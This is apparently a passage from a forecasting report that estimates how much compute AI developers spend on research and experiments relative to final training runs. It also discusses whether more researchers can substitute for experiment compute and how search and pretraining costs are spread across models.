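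The explanation is post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. They then found better ways to train models to reason through a problem step by step. Epoch AI estimates that these methods cut the pretraining compute needed for the same performance by about a factor of ten. In its simplified example, a developer who had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and still $2 million on post-training. These numbers are illustrative, and the chip-based estimate for GPT-4.5 is nearer $400 million.

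OpenAI could have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but it would have needed many more experiments first. Each experiment also takes more compute with a larger model, because the model has to work through the practice tasks before it can learn from them. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, customers had expected a GPT-5 since 2023, and OpenAI had limited time, so it chose to do as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

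In this case, OpenAI used more outer-loop compute on research that made the inner loop cheaper. If its final runs had again cost $480 million in total, R&D spending of $9 billion would imply a multiplier of about 19. If they had cost half as much, it would be about 38. Nobody has published the cost of that year's final runs, so how much the multiplier rose is unknown. But a forecaster who followed only final runs would have concluded that OpenAI was putting less compute into its main model, even though its total R&D spending had nearly doubled.

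Epoch AI expected the fall in training compute to be temporary. Developers were increasing post-training compute so quickly that it would soon make up a large part of the run, and increasing it further would then require larger runs. GPT-6 would then probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

Anthropic's recent models also suggest that training runs are smaller than the long-term trend implies. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as the source for the claim that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. The trend gives about 4 × 10^26 FLOP for a leading run. Anthropic's largest models may be among the exceptions, so this doesn't show that the trend has ended. But it is a reason not to infer the size of a company's final runs from the size of its data centres.

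### Newer figures from Anthropic and Epoch AI

Denain and Wu hoped that further share offerings would provide more data, and Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports from the filing that compute cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and was its largest operating expense. At the middle price above, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $260 million, or 5% of that quarter's compute spending. This share can't be converted into a search multiplier, because the spending includes inference and Anthropic trains several models a year.

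Based on press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. These add up to the $6.8 billion of cloud spending in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Final runs would have cost between $0.4 billion and $0.9 billion if their share was in the range found for the other three companies, but this is an extrapolation.

Anthropic has also begun to report how it uses its research compute. Its post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation among three measures that it wants the public to be able to follow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that in one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of R&D compute and research carried out by AI used about 12%. The second figure gives a rough idea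 of A, the compute used to run AI researchers. Even if none of that 12% went to their experiments, A would be only about an eighth of R&D compute.

None of these figures separates final training runs from experiments. When Epoch AI launched its explorer in September 2026, it still took this split from its 2024 estimate for OpenAI, and its *Data Insights* entries from September to early December don't include a newer one.

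Companies have started to share other measures of their training. After OpenAI published the trend in its *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text, Kaplan (2026) did the same for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The loss shows how good the pretrained models have become but, as Kaplan notes, doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. A developer could also reach the same loss whether its search was long or short.

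### How the measured multipliers compare with the anchors

The multipliers of about 4, 8 and 10 are at or just below the bottom of Byrnes's original guess of 10 to 100. They are far below the 3 × 10^9 that the genome anchor implies and the 10^17 for evolution. They are close to the 9.4 for the ASI-Arch search and higher than the 2.1 for the GPT-6 Astra team. Quintin Pope guessed less than 2 for GPT-4, but he counted only the tuning for one model, whereas the company figures include all R&D compute.

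The company figures agree with Byrnes's estimate partly by coincidence. He was counting full-length runs of a brain-like algorithm that nobody has found yet. The company figures are for thousands of smaller jobs, including data generation, expressed as the equivalent number of full runs of a familiar kind of model.

Total compute is easier to compare because it doesn't depend on what counts as a run. At the middle price above, $5 billion buys about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, or about 10^27 if experiments are half as efficient as final runs. OpenAI's R&D in 2024 therefore used about as much computation as one or two thousand human brains do in 32 years. Cotra's median for the genome anchor, 3 × 10^33 FLOP, is roughly 1.5 to 3 million times larger.

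However, no company could have shown a multiplier of 10^9 with training runs that cost $480 million each. A billion such runs would cost about $5 × 10^17, more than all the wealth in the world. A budget of $5 billion split across a billion runs would provide $5 for each, enough for about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. If transformative AI required a search as large as the genome anchor implies, company accounts would look much as they do now, and the models would eventually stop improving.

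The low multipliers reflect what companies choose to buy, which depends on budgets, deadlines and what competitors are doing, so they are not direct evidence that a small search will be enough. They are stronger evidence when combined with the progress that companies made while spending this way. While OpenAI went from GPT-4o to models that reason through hard problems, its search cost roughly ten times as much as its final runs. For a forecaster who expects the same kind of progress to lead to transformative AI, a multiplier of about 10 is a sensible starting point, which adds one order of magnitude to the final run's compute.

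These accounts are much less informative for a forecaster who thinks an essential algorithm is missing, because they record the cost of improving a design that already works. The search for a different design could need less compute than a single final run, or more than any company can afford.

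## Whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments

Company accounts give a rough idea of how much compute developers use for experiments, but not of how research would go with fewer experiments and more people. If thinking can largely replace experiments, the outer loop could use much less compute than it does now. If it can't, a shortage of chips will slow research however many people work on it.

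### Research with two inputs

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a *production function*, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. A common choice for AI research is:

R = [γ × E^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

R is research effort, E is the compute available for experiments, and L is the researchers' labour (thinking and coding). γ, which is between 0 and 1, sets the weight of compute relative to labour. σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can make up for less of the other. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can replace the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the result. At 0, research needs them in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels. At exactly 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use E^γ × L^(1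 − γ) instead.

Suppose labour rises tenfold while compute stays the same. Let both inputs start at 1 with equal weights, so that research effort also starts at 1. With an elasticity of 2, it rises to:

(0.5 × 1^0.5 + 0.5 × 10^0.5)^2 = 4.3

With an elasticity of 0.5, it rises only to:

(0.5 × 1^−1 + 0.5 × 10^−1)^−1 = 1.8

The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities. The last column gives the multiple of the current number of researchers needed to keep research effort the same after a tenfold cut in experiment compute.

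| Elasticity | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Most that extra labour can achieve | Researchers needed after a tenfold cut in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | No number is enough |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 | No number is enough |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 | 81 times as many |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit | 10 times as many |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit | 2.8 times as many |

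A tenfold increase in labour gives fairly similar results at every elasticity. The elasticity matters much more when labour grows a thousandfold or when a developer loses most of its compute.

### Estimates from four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at AI companies. They combine the production function with an equation for how fast algorithms improve:

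rate of improvement = θ × Q^φ × R^λ

Q is the current quality of the algorithms, and θ is a constant that sets the pace. If φ is below 1, each percentage improvement gets harder to find as the algorithms get better. λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.7, for instance, 4.3 times as much research effort makes algorithms improve only 2.8 times as fast.

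The estimate of the elasticity σ comes from what companies bought as prices changed. A company that wants to keep costs down uses more of whichever input has become relatively cheaper, and it switches more if its elasticity is higher. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, a company with an elasticity of 2.6 will use about 28% more compute per employee, while one with an elasticity of 0 won't change the ratio.

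The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, which gives fewer than 30 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu measured experiment compute both as total research compute and as the number of near-frontier experiments it could support. They calculated that number by dividing research compute by the company's training compute. The second measure is appropriate if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

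The two measures gave opposite answers. With total research compute, the elasticity was 2.58, which means researchers and compute were strong substitutes. With near-frontier experiments, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

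Neither number is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments is the same every year, so one of the two inputs never varies in the data. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make the inputs complements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

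### The 2025 debate about compute limits

The elasticity became a subject of debate because AI agents may soon give companies far more research labour without giving them more chips. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that a shortage of compute would soon limit the resulting speed-up. Researchers have to run experiments to learn what works, and as they use up the easy ideas, they need more experiments for each new improvement. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, it expected the speed-up to fade before software efficiency had improved tenfold.

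Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He calculated that an elasticity of about 0.7 would limit AI progress to six times its current speed, even with unlimited researchers of superhuman ability. He found any limit below ten times implausible, because such researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, choose better ideas and make all the code more efficient. A washing machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment, so elasticity estimates from manufacturing may be too low for AI.

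He also argued that those estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas the dispute is about increases of many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers rather than better ones. In a survey he cites of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Davidson's own range for σ is roughly 0.83 to 1, which implies that compute would matter little at first but could become a serious limit later.

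His argument about the speed limit is partly circular, because the limit follows from the elasticity in dispute. It is still useful, because researchers can judge what they would do with unlimited help more easily than they can estimate σ. The table may also understate the value of extra labour. It assumes that neither input is scarcer today, but companies' compute has grown faster than their staff. If the two are complements, people may now be the scarcer input.

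*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, Epoch AI, 2025) shows that compute can hold research back even without a hard limit. Ho and Whitfill estimate the *returns to research*, r, defined so that doubling research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, AI systems that do all the research can improve themselves at an accelerating pace. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r as 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI.

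Those estimates leave out the need for compute. Ho and Whitfill put compute at about two-thirds of research spending, which makes γ about two-thirds when σ is 1. Doubling the number of researchers then multiplies research effort by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase, and r falls to a third of its former value, between 0.4 and 0.6. On these figures, returns no longer look high enough for an accelerating process, although Davidson had written that they looked comfortably high enough without a hard limit. Ho and Whitfill consider their own data weak, partly because counting papers on language models misses ideas that came from computer vision.

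How well more researchers can make up for fewer experiments depends largely on whether experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. Davidson argued that the supply of experiments isn't fixed, because better algorithms let a company run more experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. One objection is that better algorithms also let the company train more capable models, so the number of near-frontier experiments it can run stays the same. Davidson replied that this number had fallen over the previous decade, because training runs had grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, but algorithmic progress had not slowed. This is the best evidence against the near-zero elasticity, but it isn't conclusive, because the number of researchers grew during the same period. By September 2026, Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, were calling the evidence on compute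 limits mixed.

### Experiments on thinking and compute

Ho and Whitfill called for controlled experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. In related work, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) fixed the research problem and measured how much compute different researchers needed to reach the same result. A person or an AI model decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent did all the coding. The eight tasks included choosing training data and fine-tuning a model, and each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

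Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best expert on each task. The experts needed 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At the other extreme, the experts could match the final score of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, with about 7% of the compute it used. Claude Opus 5.5's better judgement was therefore worth about as much as giving o1 33 times the compute.

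More thinking by the same model also seemed to help. When Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments instead of waiting for results, it needed 1.38 times less compute than with the normal setup, though the interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes no effect. The total cost per attempt rose by 53%, or roughly $140 by their figures, to save about $30 of chip time. But the same thinking would be well worth paying for if the experiment ran on thousands of chips.

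Other tests of AI research agents also suggest that thinking is the scarcer input on small tasks. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), giving an agent more powerful chips brought no consistent improvement, because the agent designed its experiments poorly. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents made most of their gains early and typically levelled off after about nine hours. In *PrimeScientist* (2026), an agent that spent part of its budget on planning did as well as or better than an agent without this planning, and made fewer research attempts on the six tasks (112 compared with 158).

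This evidence supports substitution between thinking and compute for experiments that fit on one or a few machines, but none of these tests estimates σ for a company that trains leading models. Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks also had quick, reliable scores. Hiding the scoring method on four of them roughly halved the models' efficiency, although that drop was not statistically significant. When Jaffe and Sherburn had a model check hundreds of the submissions, it found none with a truly new component, so the results are better evidence about refining known methods than about finding a new kind of algorithm.

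Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment at the companies in which each team gets random amounts of labour and compute. Since this would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers might not settle much. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, and few managers could tell those apart. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), an economic model, leaves the effect of limited experiment compute to future research.

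### How small runs stand in for large ones

Researchers save the most compute by testing ideas on small models. They train a series of models of increasing size, fit a scaling law to the models' prediction errors, and extend the curve to the size they plan to train. They can do this for two designs to predict which will be better at full size, without a full training run of either.

Developers also have to adjust the training settings, because the best learning rate for a small model may be wrong for a large one. They can find the best rate at several sizes and fit a smooth curve through the results. Alternatively, they can scale a network's starting weights and updates so that the best learning rate stays nearly constant as the network gets wider, then tune a small network and copy the value to a wider one.

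In Whitfill and Wu's second model, a factor x represents the compute saved by running trials smaller than a full run. If trials with a thousandth of a full run's compute are informative enough, x is 1,000, and you could run a thousand trials with the compute for one full run. A fixed x doesn't affect the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. But if better researchers can learn more from smaller trials, x rises with labour, and labour replaces compute as Davidson expects.

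Small trials can take very little compute. The training runs for *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) took about 3,624 GPU-hours, not counting pilot and failed runs. That is about a fifty-thousandth of the chip-hours estimated for GPT-4.5.

The method's weakness is that small errors in the fitted curve grow the further it is extended. Suppose the reducible part of a model's error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.093, but researchers measure the exponent as −0.088. If they extend the curve to 10,000 times more compute, they will predict the performance of a model trained with 1.6 times less compute than the large model actually uses. An error of that size would be enough to hide many of the improvements they are looking for.

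### Gains that grow with scale

A more serious problem is that some improvements help large models much more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed known improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements they tested, including the switch to the transformer, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Adding other researchers' estimates for changes they couldn't test brought the total reduction to less than a factor of 100.

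They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the main design for language models before 2017, at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The transformer was about 8 times more efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times more efficient at a higher one. By extending the curves to the compute levels of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers increased efficiency by a factor of 352.

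Another gain came from correcting earlier advice on how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan, then at OpenAI, and his colleagues used scaling laws to work out the split, but they recommended too little data, partly because their models were small. DeepMind researchers corrected this in 2022 with their work on Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that at the 2023 scale, the correction made training 3.7 times more efficient, assuming developers had followed the earlier advice. Improvements that don't depend on scale contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplying the three gains gives a total of about 3,360, and in logarithmic terms the two that depend on scale account for 88% of it. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be as low as 20.

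These figures are extrapolated from small runs. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the curves extend roughly five orders of magnitude beyond it. The exact factors are therefore uncertain, but the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slope by 25%. A factor of about 6.5 of the original 22,000 also remains unexplained.

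The results are stronger evidence that researchers misjudge the size of improvements in small trials than that they miss improvements entirely. The transformer was already ahead in the smallest experiments, and its advantage was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. Researchers could see that it was better without knowing how much better it would become. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that some designs might do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. A search that compared designs at a single small size would reject these. Training each candidate at several sizes and comparing the slopes could reveal some of them, but it would take more compute and more care.

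The findings also weaken Davidson's argument that progress continued with fewer near-frontier experiments. If the transformer becomes more valuable as training runs grow, measured algorithmic progress can continue for years without many new discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the measurement depends on the baseline. A series of ever-larger transformers with one later improvement appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but only has a constant twofold advantage over transformers that lack the improvement. If companies stopped increasing the compute of their training runs, the yearly gain from research could fall even if they kept all their researchers.

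### Counting the search in FLOP or in people

How a forecaster should use the search multiplier depends on which of Whitfill and Wu's two measures they choose. Suppose a company spends 9 times the compute of its final run on experiments, which gives a multiplier of 10, and the final run then becomes 100 times larger. If experiments have to grow in proportion, the multiplier stays at 10. If the old experiments are still enough, total compute is 109 times that of the original run, and the multiplier falls to 1.09. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the truth is between these two cases. Many minor improvements can be tested on small models with a fixed amount of compute, while the few that matter most may need experiments that grow with the final run.

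A count in FLOP leaves out human research, which a forecaster cannot convert into FLOP without knowing σ. Estimates of σ run from about 0 to 2.6, so it seems best to record experiments in FLOP and human research in years of work. If staff and compute keep growing together as they have in the past, the uncertainty about σ has little effect on a forecast, because the past rate of progress already reflects both. It has a much larger effect if one input grows far faster than the other.

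AI agents could make labour grow in this way. Their compute should keep its own term, A, in the formula for total compute, because a FLOP an agent uses to choose an experiment may be worth much more or much less than one used to run it.

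## Spreading the cost of research and pretraining over many models

A good experiment can benefit many models. When researchers find a better network design or training setting, they can use it in later models, and other companies may copy it. Developers also reuse pretraining, by training one large base model and turning it into several products. *Amortization* means dividing these one-time costs among all the models that benefit:

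cost per model = S/N + P/M + F

S is the compute used for the search, and N is the number of models that use its results. P is the compute used for pretraining, and M is the number of models built on the same base. F is the compute used for a model's own further training.

Suppose the search costs $900 million, pretraining costs $90 million, and each model's further training costs $10 million:

| Models sharing the search and the base | Share of search | Share of pretraining | Further training | Cost per model |
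|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $900 million | $90 million | $10 million | $1 billion |
| 10 | $90 million | $9 million | $10 million | $109 million |
| 1,000 | $0.9 million | $0.09 million | $10 million | $11 million |

With a thousand models, further training makes up nearly all of the average cost per model, because sharing doesn't reduce it. The total cost still rises, from $1 billion for one model to about $11 billion for a thousand.

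N and M often differ. If a thousand models use the results of the search but each base supports only ten, each model's share of pretraining is $9 million and its full cost is about $20 million.

### Shared genomes and copied weights

In biology, evolution did the search, and every human benefits from it. Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP, divided among the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, comes to 10^30 FLOP each. That is a million times the 10^24 FLOP of one lifetime of learning, so the search is by far the larger cost even when all of humanity shares it. (The same search also produced every other animal, so charging all of it to humans is harsh.)

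The parallel fails for pretraining because nobody can copy an adult's synapses into a baby. Each person has to learn to see, talk and read from the beginning, although teachers and books make this faster. A developer can copy a model's trained weights for little more than the cost of storing and sending a file. Excluding the compute needed to run the copies, a 10^24 FLOP training run spread over a million copies would come to 10^18 FLOP per copy, which a human brain performs in about 17 minutes.

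The raw lifetime anchor therefore counts the compute one more person's brain uses while growing up, and excludes the compute evolution used to produce the human genome.

### Research costs in OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI reportedly spreads its research costs over several years. This makes sense if the results stay useful for that long, but it means the accounts don't show how much the company spent in any one year. The estimate of $5 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 depends on Epoch AI's assumption that the $1 billion of research compute in the accounts was half of what the company bought that year.

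Other assumptions are possible. The table shows how they change the search multiplier, using $3 billion for training compute and about $480 million for final runs:

| Assumption about the $1 billion | Research compute bought in 2024 | Total R&D compute | Search multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is the full amount | $1 billion | $4 billion | 8.3 |
| It is half of 2024's research (Epoch AI) | $2 billion | $5 billion | 10.4 |
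| It is half of 2024's research plus half of 2023's, which was a third as large | $1.5 billion | $4.5 billion | 9.4 |
| It is a third of 2024's research | $3 billion | $6 billion | 12.5 |

The highest multiplier is only 1.5 times the lowest, or less than a fifth of an order of magnitude. The accounting rule matters more for the company's reported profit than for a forecast.

### The Evolved Transformer dispute

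Researchers have disagreed more sharply about how to account for the compute used in an automated search. In 2019, a team at Google used neural architecture search to improve the transformer. The resulting model, the Evolved Transformer, translated English to German about as well as a large ordinary transformer and took less compute to train.

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated that the search had emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide, about five times the lifetime emissions of an average car, including fuel. They listed this figure in a table under "Training one model", just below the 192 pounds for training a large transformer without a search. They also estimated that renting the GPUs for the search would have cost between $0.9 million and $3.2 million.

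*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) recalculated the emissions from records of the search. David So, the first author of the paper on the search, was a co-author. The search had run on 200 of Google's TPU v2 chips for 6.8 days and emitted 3.2 tonnes, so the earlier estimate was 88 times too high. A factor of 18.7 came from assuming that every trial was full size, when the search had used a small stand-in task. The remaining factor of about 4.7 came from Google's efficient chips and data centre.

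The error came from Strubell and colleagues' GPU estimate. The search had run for 979 million training steps, as many as 3,263 ordinary runs of 300,000 steps. At ten hours per run on a TPU, they calculated a total of 32,623 hours, almost exactly what 200 chips would do in 6.8 days. But the GPU estimate, which they used for the emissions figure, assumed 84 hours per run on eight GPUs, the time needed to train the *large* transformer.

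Even with this mistake corrected, we still have to decide how many models to spread the search over. Patterson and colleagues argued that developers run such a search once for each type of problem and set of possible designs, rather than once for each model. They compared it to using a supercomputer to design an efficient light bulb, where nobody would add the simulation's full emissions to every bulb sold. Google had already reused the Evolved Transformer in Meena, a chatbot, without a new search. Patterson and colleagues estimated that this reuse saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions, about 15 times what the search had emitted.

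Even with the correct figures, the search used 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP, about 280 times as much as one training run of the model it was designed for, the Evolved Transformer for translation. Counting the whole search toward that model gives a multiplier of about 280. Meena's training run used 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so counting the whole search toward Meena would add less than 3%.

The size of the later models therefore matters as much as their number. Each translation run with the new design saved about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, so developers would have needed some 500 such runs to recover the compute used in the search, whereas a single training run of Meena saved enough to recover it. The formula divides the search compute equally among models, which is simple, but dividing it in proportion to their training compute would often be fairer.

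Reuse also ends when a better design appears. According to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), the Evolved Transformer was about 1.3 times as fast as the original transformer at the same quality, but by 2021 another search had found Primer, which was 4.2 times as fast. A forecaster who spreads a search's compute over a thousand future models assumes that nobody will replace its result before all those models are trained.

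Patterson and colleagues were right about the emissions and about the cost of an average model. But Strubell and colleagues also asked whether a very small improvement in translation was worth at least $150,000 of computing. Counting the whole search was reasonable for that question, since nobody could have trained the first Evolved Transformer without it.

### Development compute in open models

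*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models and training methods, used 459 megawatt-hours to develop its OLMo models and 913 for the final training runs. Development included 813 runs to choose settings, data and designs. Measured by energy use, it took a third of the total computing, and the search multiplier was 1.5.

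Development took a much larger share of compute for a later family, Olmo 3. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted 6.85 million GPU-hours of development and 1.49 million of final training, a multiplier of 5.6 on final training. Development's share of total compute therefore rose from about 33% to 82%. They give the starting share as about 50%, but the earlier study had found that development was 50% of *final training*, not of total compute.

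They attribute the increase to the larger number of training stages. The earlier models mainly needed pretraining, whereas the Olmo 3 models also went through several kinds of post-training, each with its own settings and data to test. Development made up 68.5% of the GPU-hours for pretraining, but more than 91% for every post-training stage. The explanation is plausible, but two projects from one institute aren't enough to show how common the pattern is.

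The totals leave out synthetic data generation, which the team ran on a different kind of chip. A rough estimate that includes it can use emissions, which were 647 tonnes for final runs, 2,757 for development and 675 for data generation. The multiplier is 6.3 if data generation counts as search and 3.1 if it counts as part of training.

Olmo 3 also supplies real numbers for the amortization formula. The institute released four models: a reasoning version, Think, and an ordinary instruction-following version, Instruct, at each of two sizes. The two larger models share a base that took 1.12 million GPU-hours to train. If all four models share development equally, the costs of the larger two are:

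| GPU-hours | Share of development | Share of base | Further training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Think | 1.71 million | 0.56 million | 97,000 | 2.37 million |
| Larger Instruct | 1.71 million | 0.56 million | 7,000 | 2.28 million |

When the shared compute is included, the two models appear to need almost the same number of GPU-hours. Once the base exists, however, Think needs nearly 14 times as many GPU-hours as Instruct, because it has to generate very long answers during reinforcement learning. If developers built hundreds of models on the same base, this difference would outweigh each model's share of the common compute. If the institute had wanted only the larger Think model and still needed all the same development work, that model would have taken about 8.1 million GPU-hours.

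New kinds of model may need much more search. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues studied the logs of Moshi, a real-time spoken conversation model from the AI lab Kyutai. Its developers did 3,534 training runs on the most innovative parts over nine months. Final runs used less than 4% of the compute, while design and tuning used 71%, and debugging and failed runs used almost 14%.

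Total compute for Moshi's fairly standard language model was about 6.5 times the compute used in its final training run, but for the main speech model it was about 40 times. López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute the difference to novelty. The speech model also started from the language model's trained weights, so its final run could be short, which may explain part of its higher ratio. Another 11% of the compute went to safety analyses and *ablation studies*, which remove parts of a system to measure how much they help. Much of this work supported the published paper and the release, and developers could have built the model without it.

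Moshi is only one project, but it is a reason to allow a higher multiplier if transformative AI needs an unfamiliar design. A forecaster could use about 5 to 10 for a larger version of a known kind of model and 40 for a new kind. Using 40 instead of 5 to 10 would add 0.6 to 0.9 orders of magnitude to the estimate.

### What followers can skip

A company that starts later can save compute by using what others have already learned. For example, Strubell and colleagues went through the logs of a language-processing system they had developed earlier and found 4,789 training jobs, which took about 240,000 GPU-hours. Training the system once took 120 GPU-hours. They estimated that adapting it to a new dataset would take 24 jobs, or 2,880 GPU-hours, about 1.2% of the compute used in the original research.

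Companies can learn from competitors even without access to their code. Denain and Wu list several ways to do this, including publications, rumours, close study of a model's behaviour, and *distillation*, which means training on another model's answers. A company that learns only that something is possible may still use that knowledge to concentrate its own research there.

These kinds of knowledge save different amounts of compute. Suppose there are five lines of research with twenty ideas each, and only one of the hundred ideas works. Testing an idea takes 5% of the compute of a full run. A company that tests the ideas in random order will need about 50 tests on average, which use as much compute as 2.5 full runs. If a competitor's product reveals which line of research succeeded, the average falls to about ten tests, or half a run. If the competitor publishes the idea, one test is enough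 to confirm it.

Distillation can also reduce the cost of making training data, which for Olmo 3 produced more emissions than the final runs. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, which may help explain MiniMax's low search multiplier. But there are weak signs that Z.ai used distillation too, and its multiplier was much closer to OpenAI's. Z.ai's GLM-5 often gives its name as Claude, although it could have learned this from AI-written text on the web.

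Distillation also requires a model that already has the desired abilities, so it can help a second company catch up with the first transformative model but can't help the first company build it. The first company can, however, use published research. Even the leading developer builds on others' results for most questions, so it has to do only the search that nobody else has done and shared.

### The first model and the average model

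A timeline forecast needs the cost of the first transformative model, which can be far higher than the amortized cost per model. In the example at the start of this section, the first model costs $1 billion and each later one costs $10 million, so the average over a thousand models is $11 million. A company with $11 million could not build the first model, because it would have to pay for the search and pretraining up front. Using the average would understate the first model's cost by a factor of about 90.

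Plans for future models can still affect when the first one arrives, because they affect its budget. Investors may pay $1 billion for a first model because they expect to sell a thousand more, or to run millions of copies of the first one. Amortization helps explain how much a company is willing to spend, but it doesn't reduce the compute the company needs.

The cost of the first model, counted from today, is:

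remaining cost = search still to do + pretraining still to do + further training

A forecast that starts from current algorithms should not count the compute used in past search if the developer knows the results and they still apply to the model it wants to build. The invention of the transformer meets both conditions, since its design is public and still applies to new models.

Suppose a transformative model needs $900 million of search, and a company has done $600 million of it. The company still has to spend $300 million on search and $100 million on pretraining and further training, for a total of $400 million. If half of the completed work is secret, a competitor also has to repeat $300 million of search, which raises its total to $700 million. The company may also have to repeat some work, for example if settings it chose on small models turn out to be wrong for a much larger one.

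Pretraining may also be done already, if the first transformative model comes from further training of an existing base model. But the remaining work may still take a lot of compute. In Olmo 3, reinforcement learning used about 1.4 million GPU-hours across all the models, mostly for experiments. This was more than the final training of the larger base model used.

Because research compute grows so fast, past search is usually a small part of the total in FLOP. With growth by a factor of g each year, the fraction of all search that is complete T years before the model arrives is:

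fraction complete = 1 / g^T

If compute grows 3.6 times a year, 28% of the total has been used one year before the model arrives, 8% two years before and 2% three years before. Josh You of Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the later rate, the company spends as much in four days as it did in all of 2023. Subtracting past search therefore makes little difference to the compute total unless the model is very close, even if that search produced the most important ideas.

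The search for future algorithmic improvements has not been done yet, so a forecaster who assumes that algorithms will be ten times better by 2030 has to set aside part of the compute budget for the experiments that will produce those improvements.

Forecasters should also count past search when they use it to estimate how much search the next advance will take. If the last major advance took the equivalent of ten full runs, that is evidence that the next one may take about as many. The developer has already spent that compute, but this doesn't reduce the amount the next advance will need.

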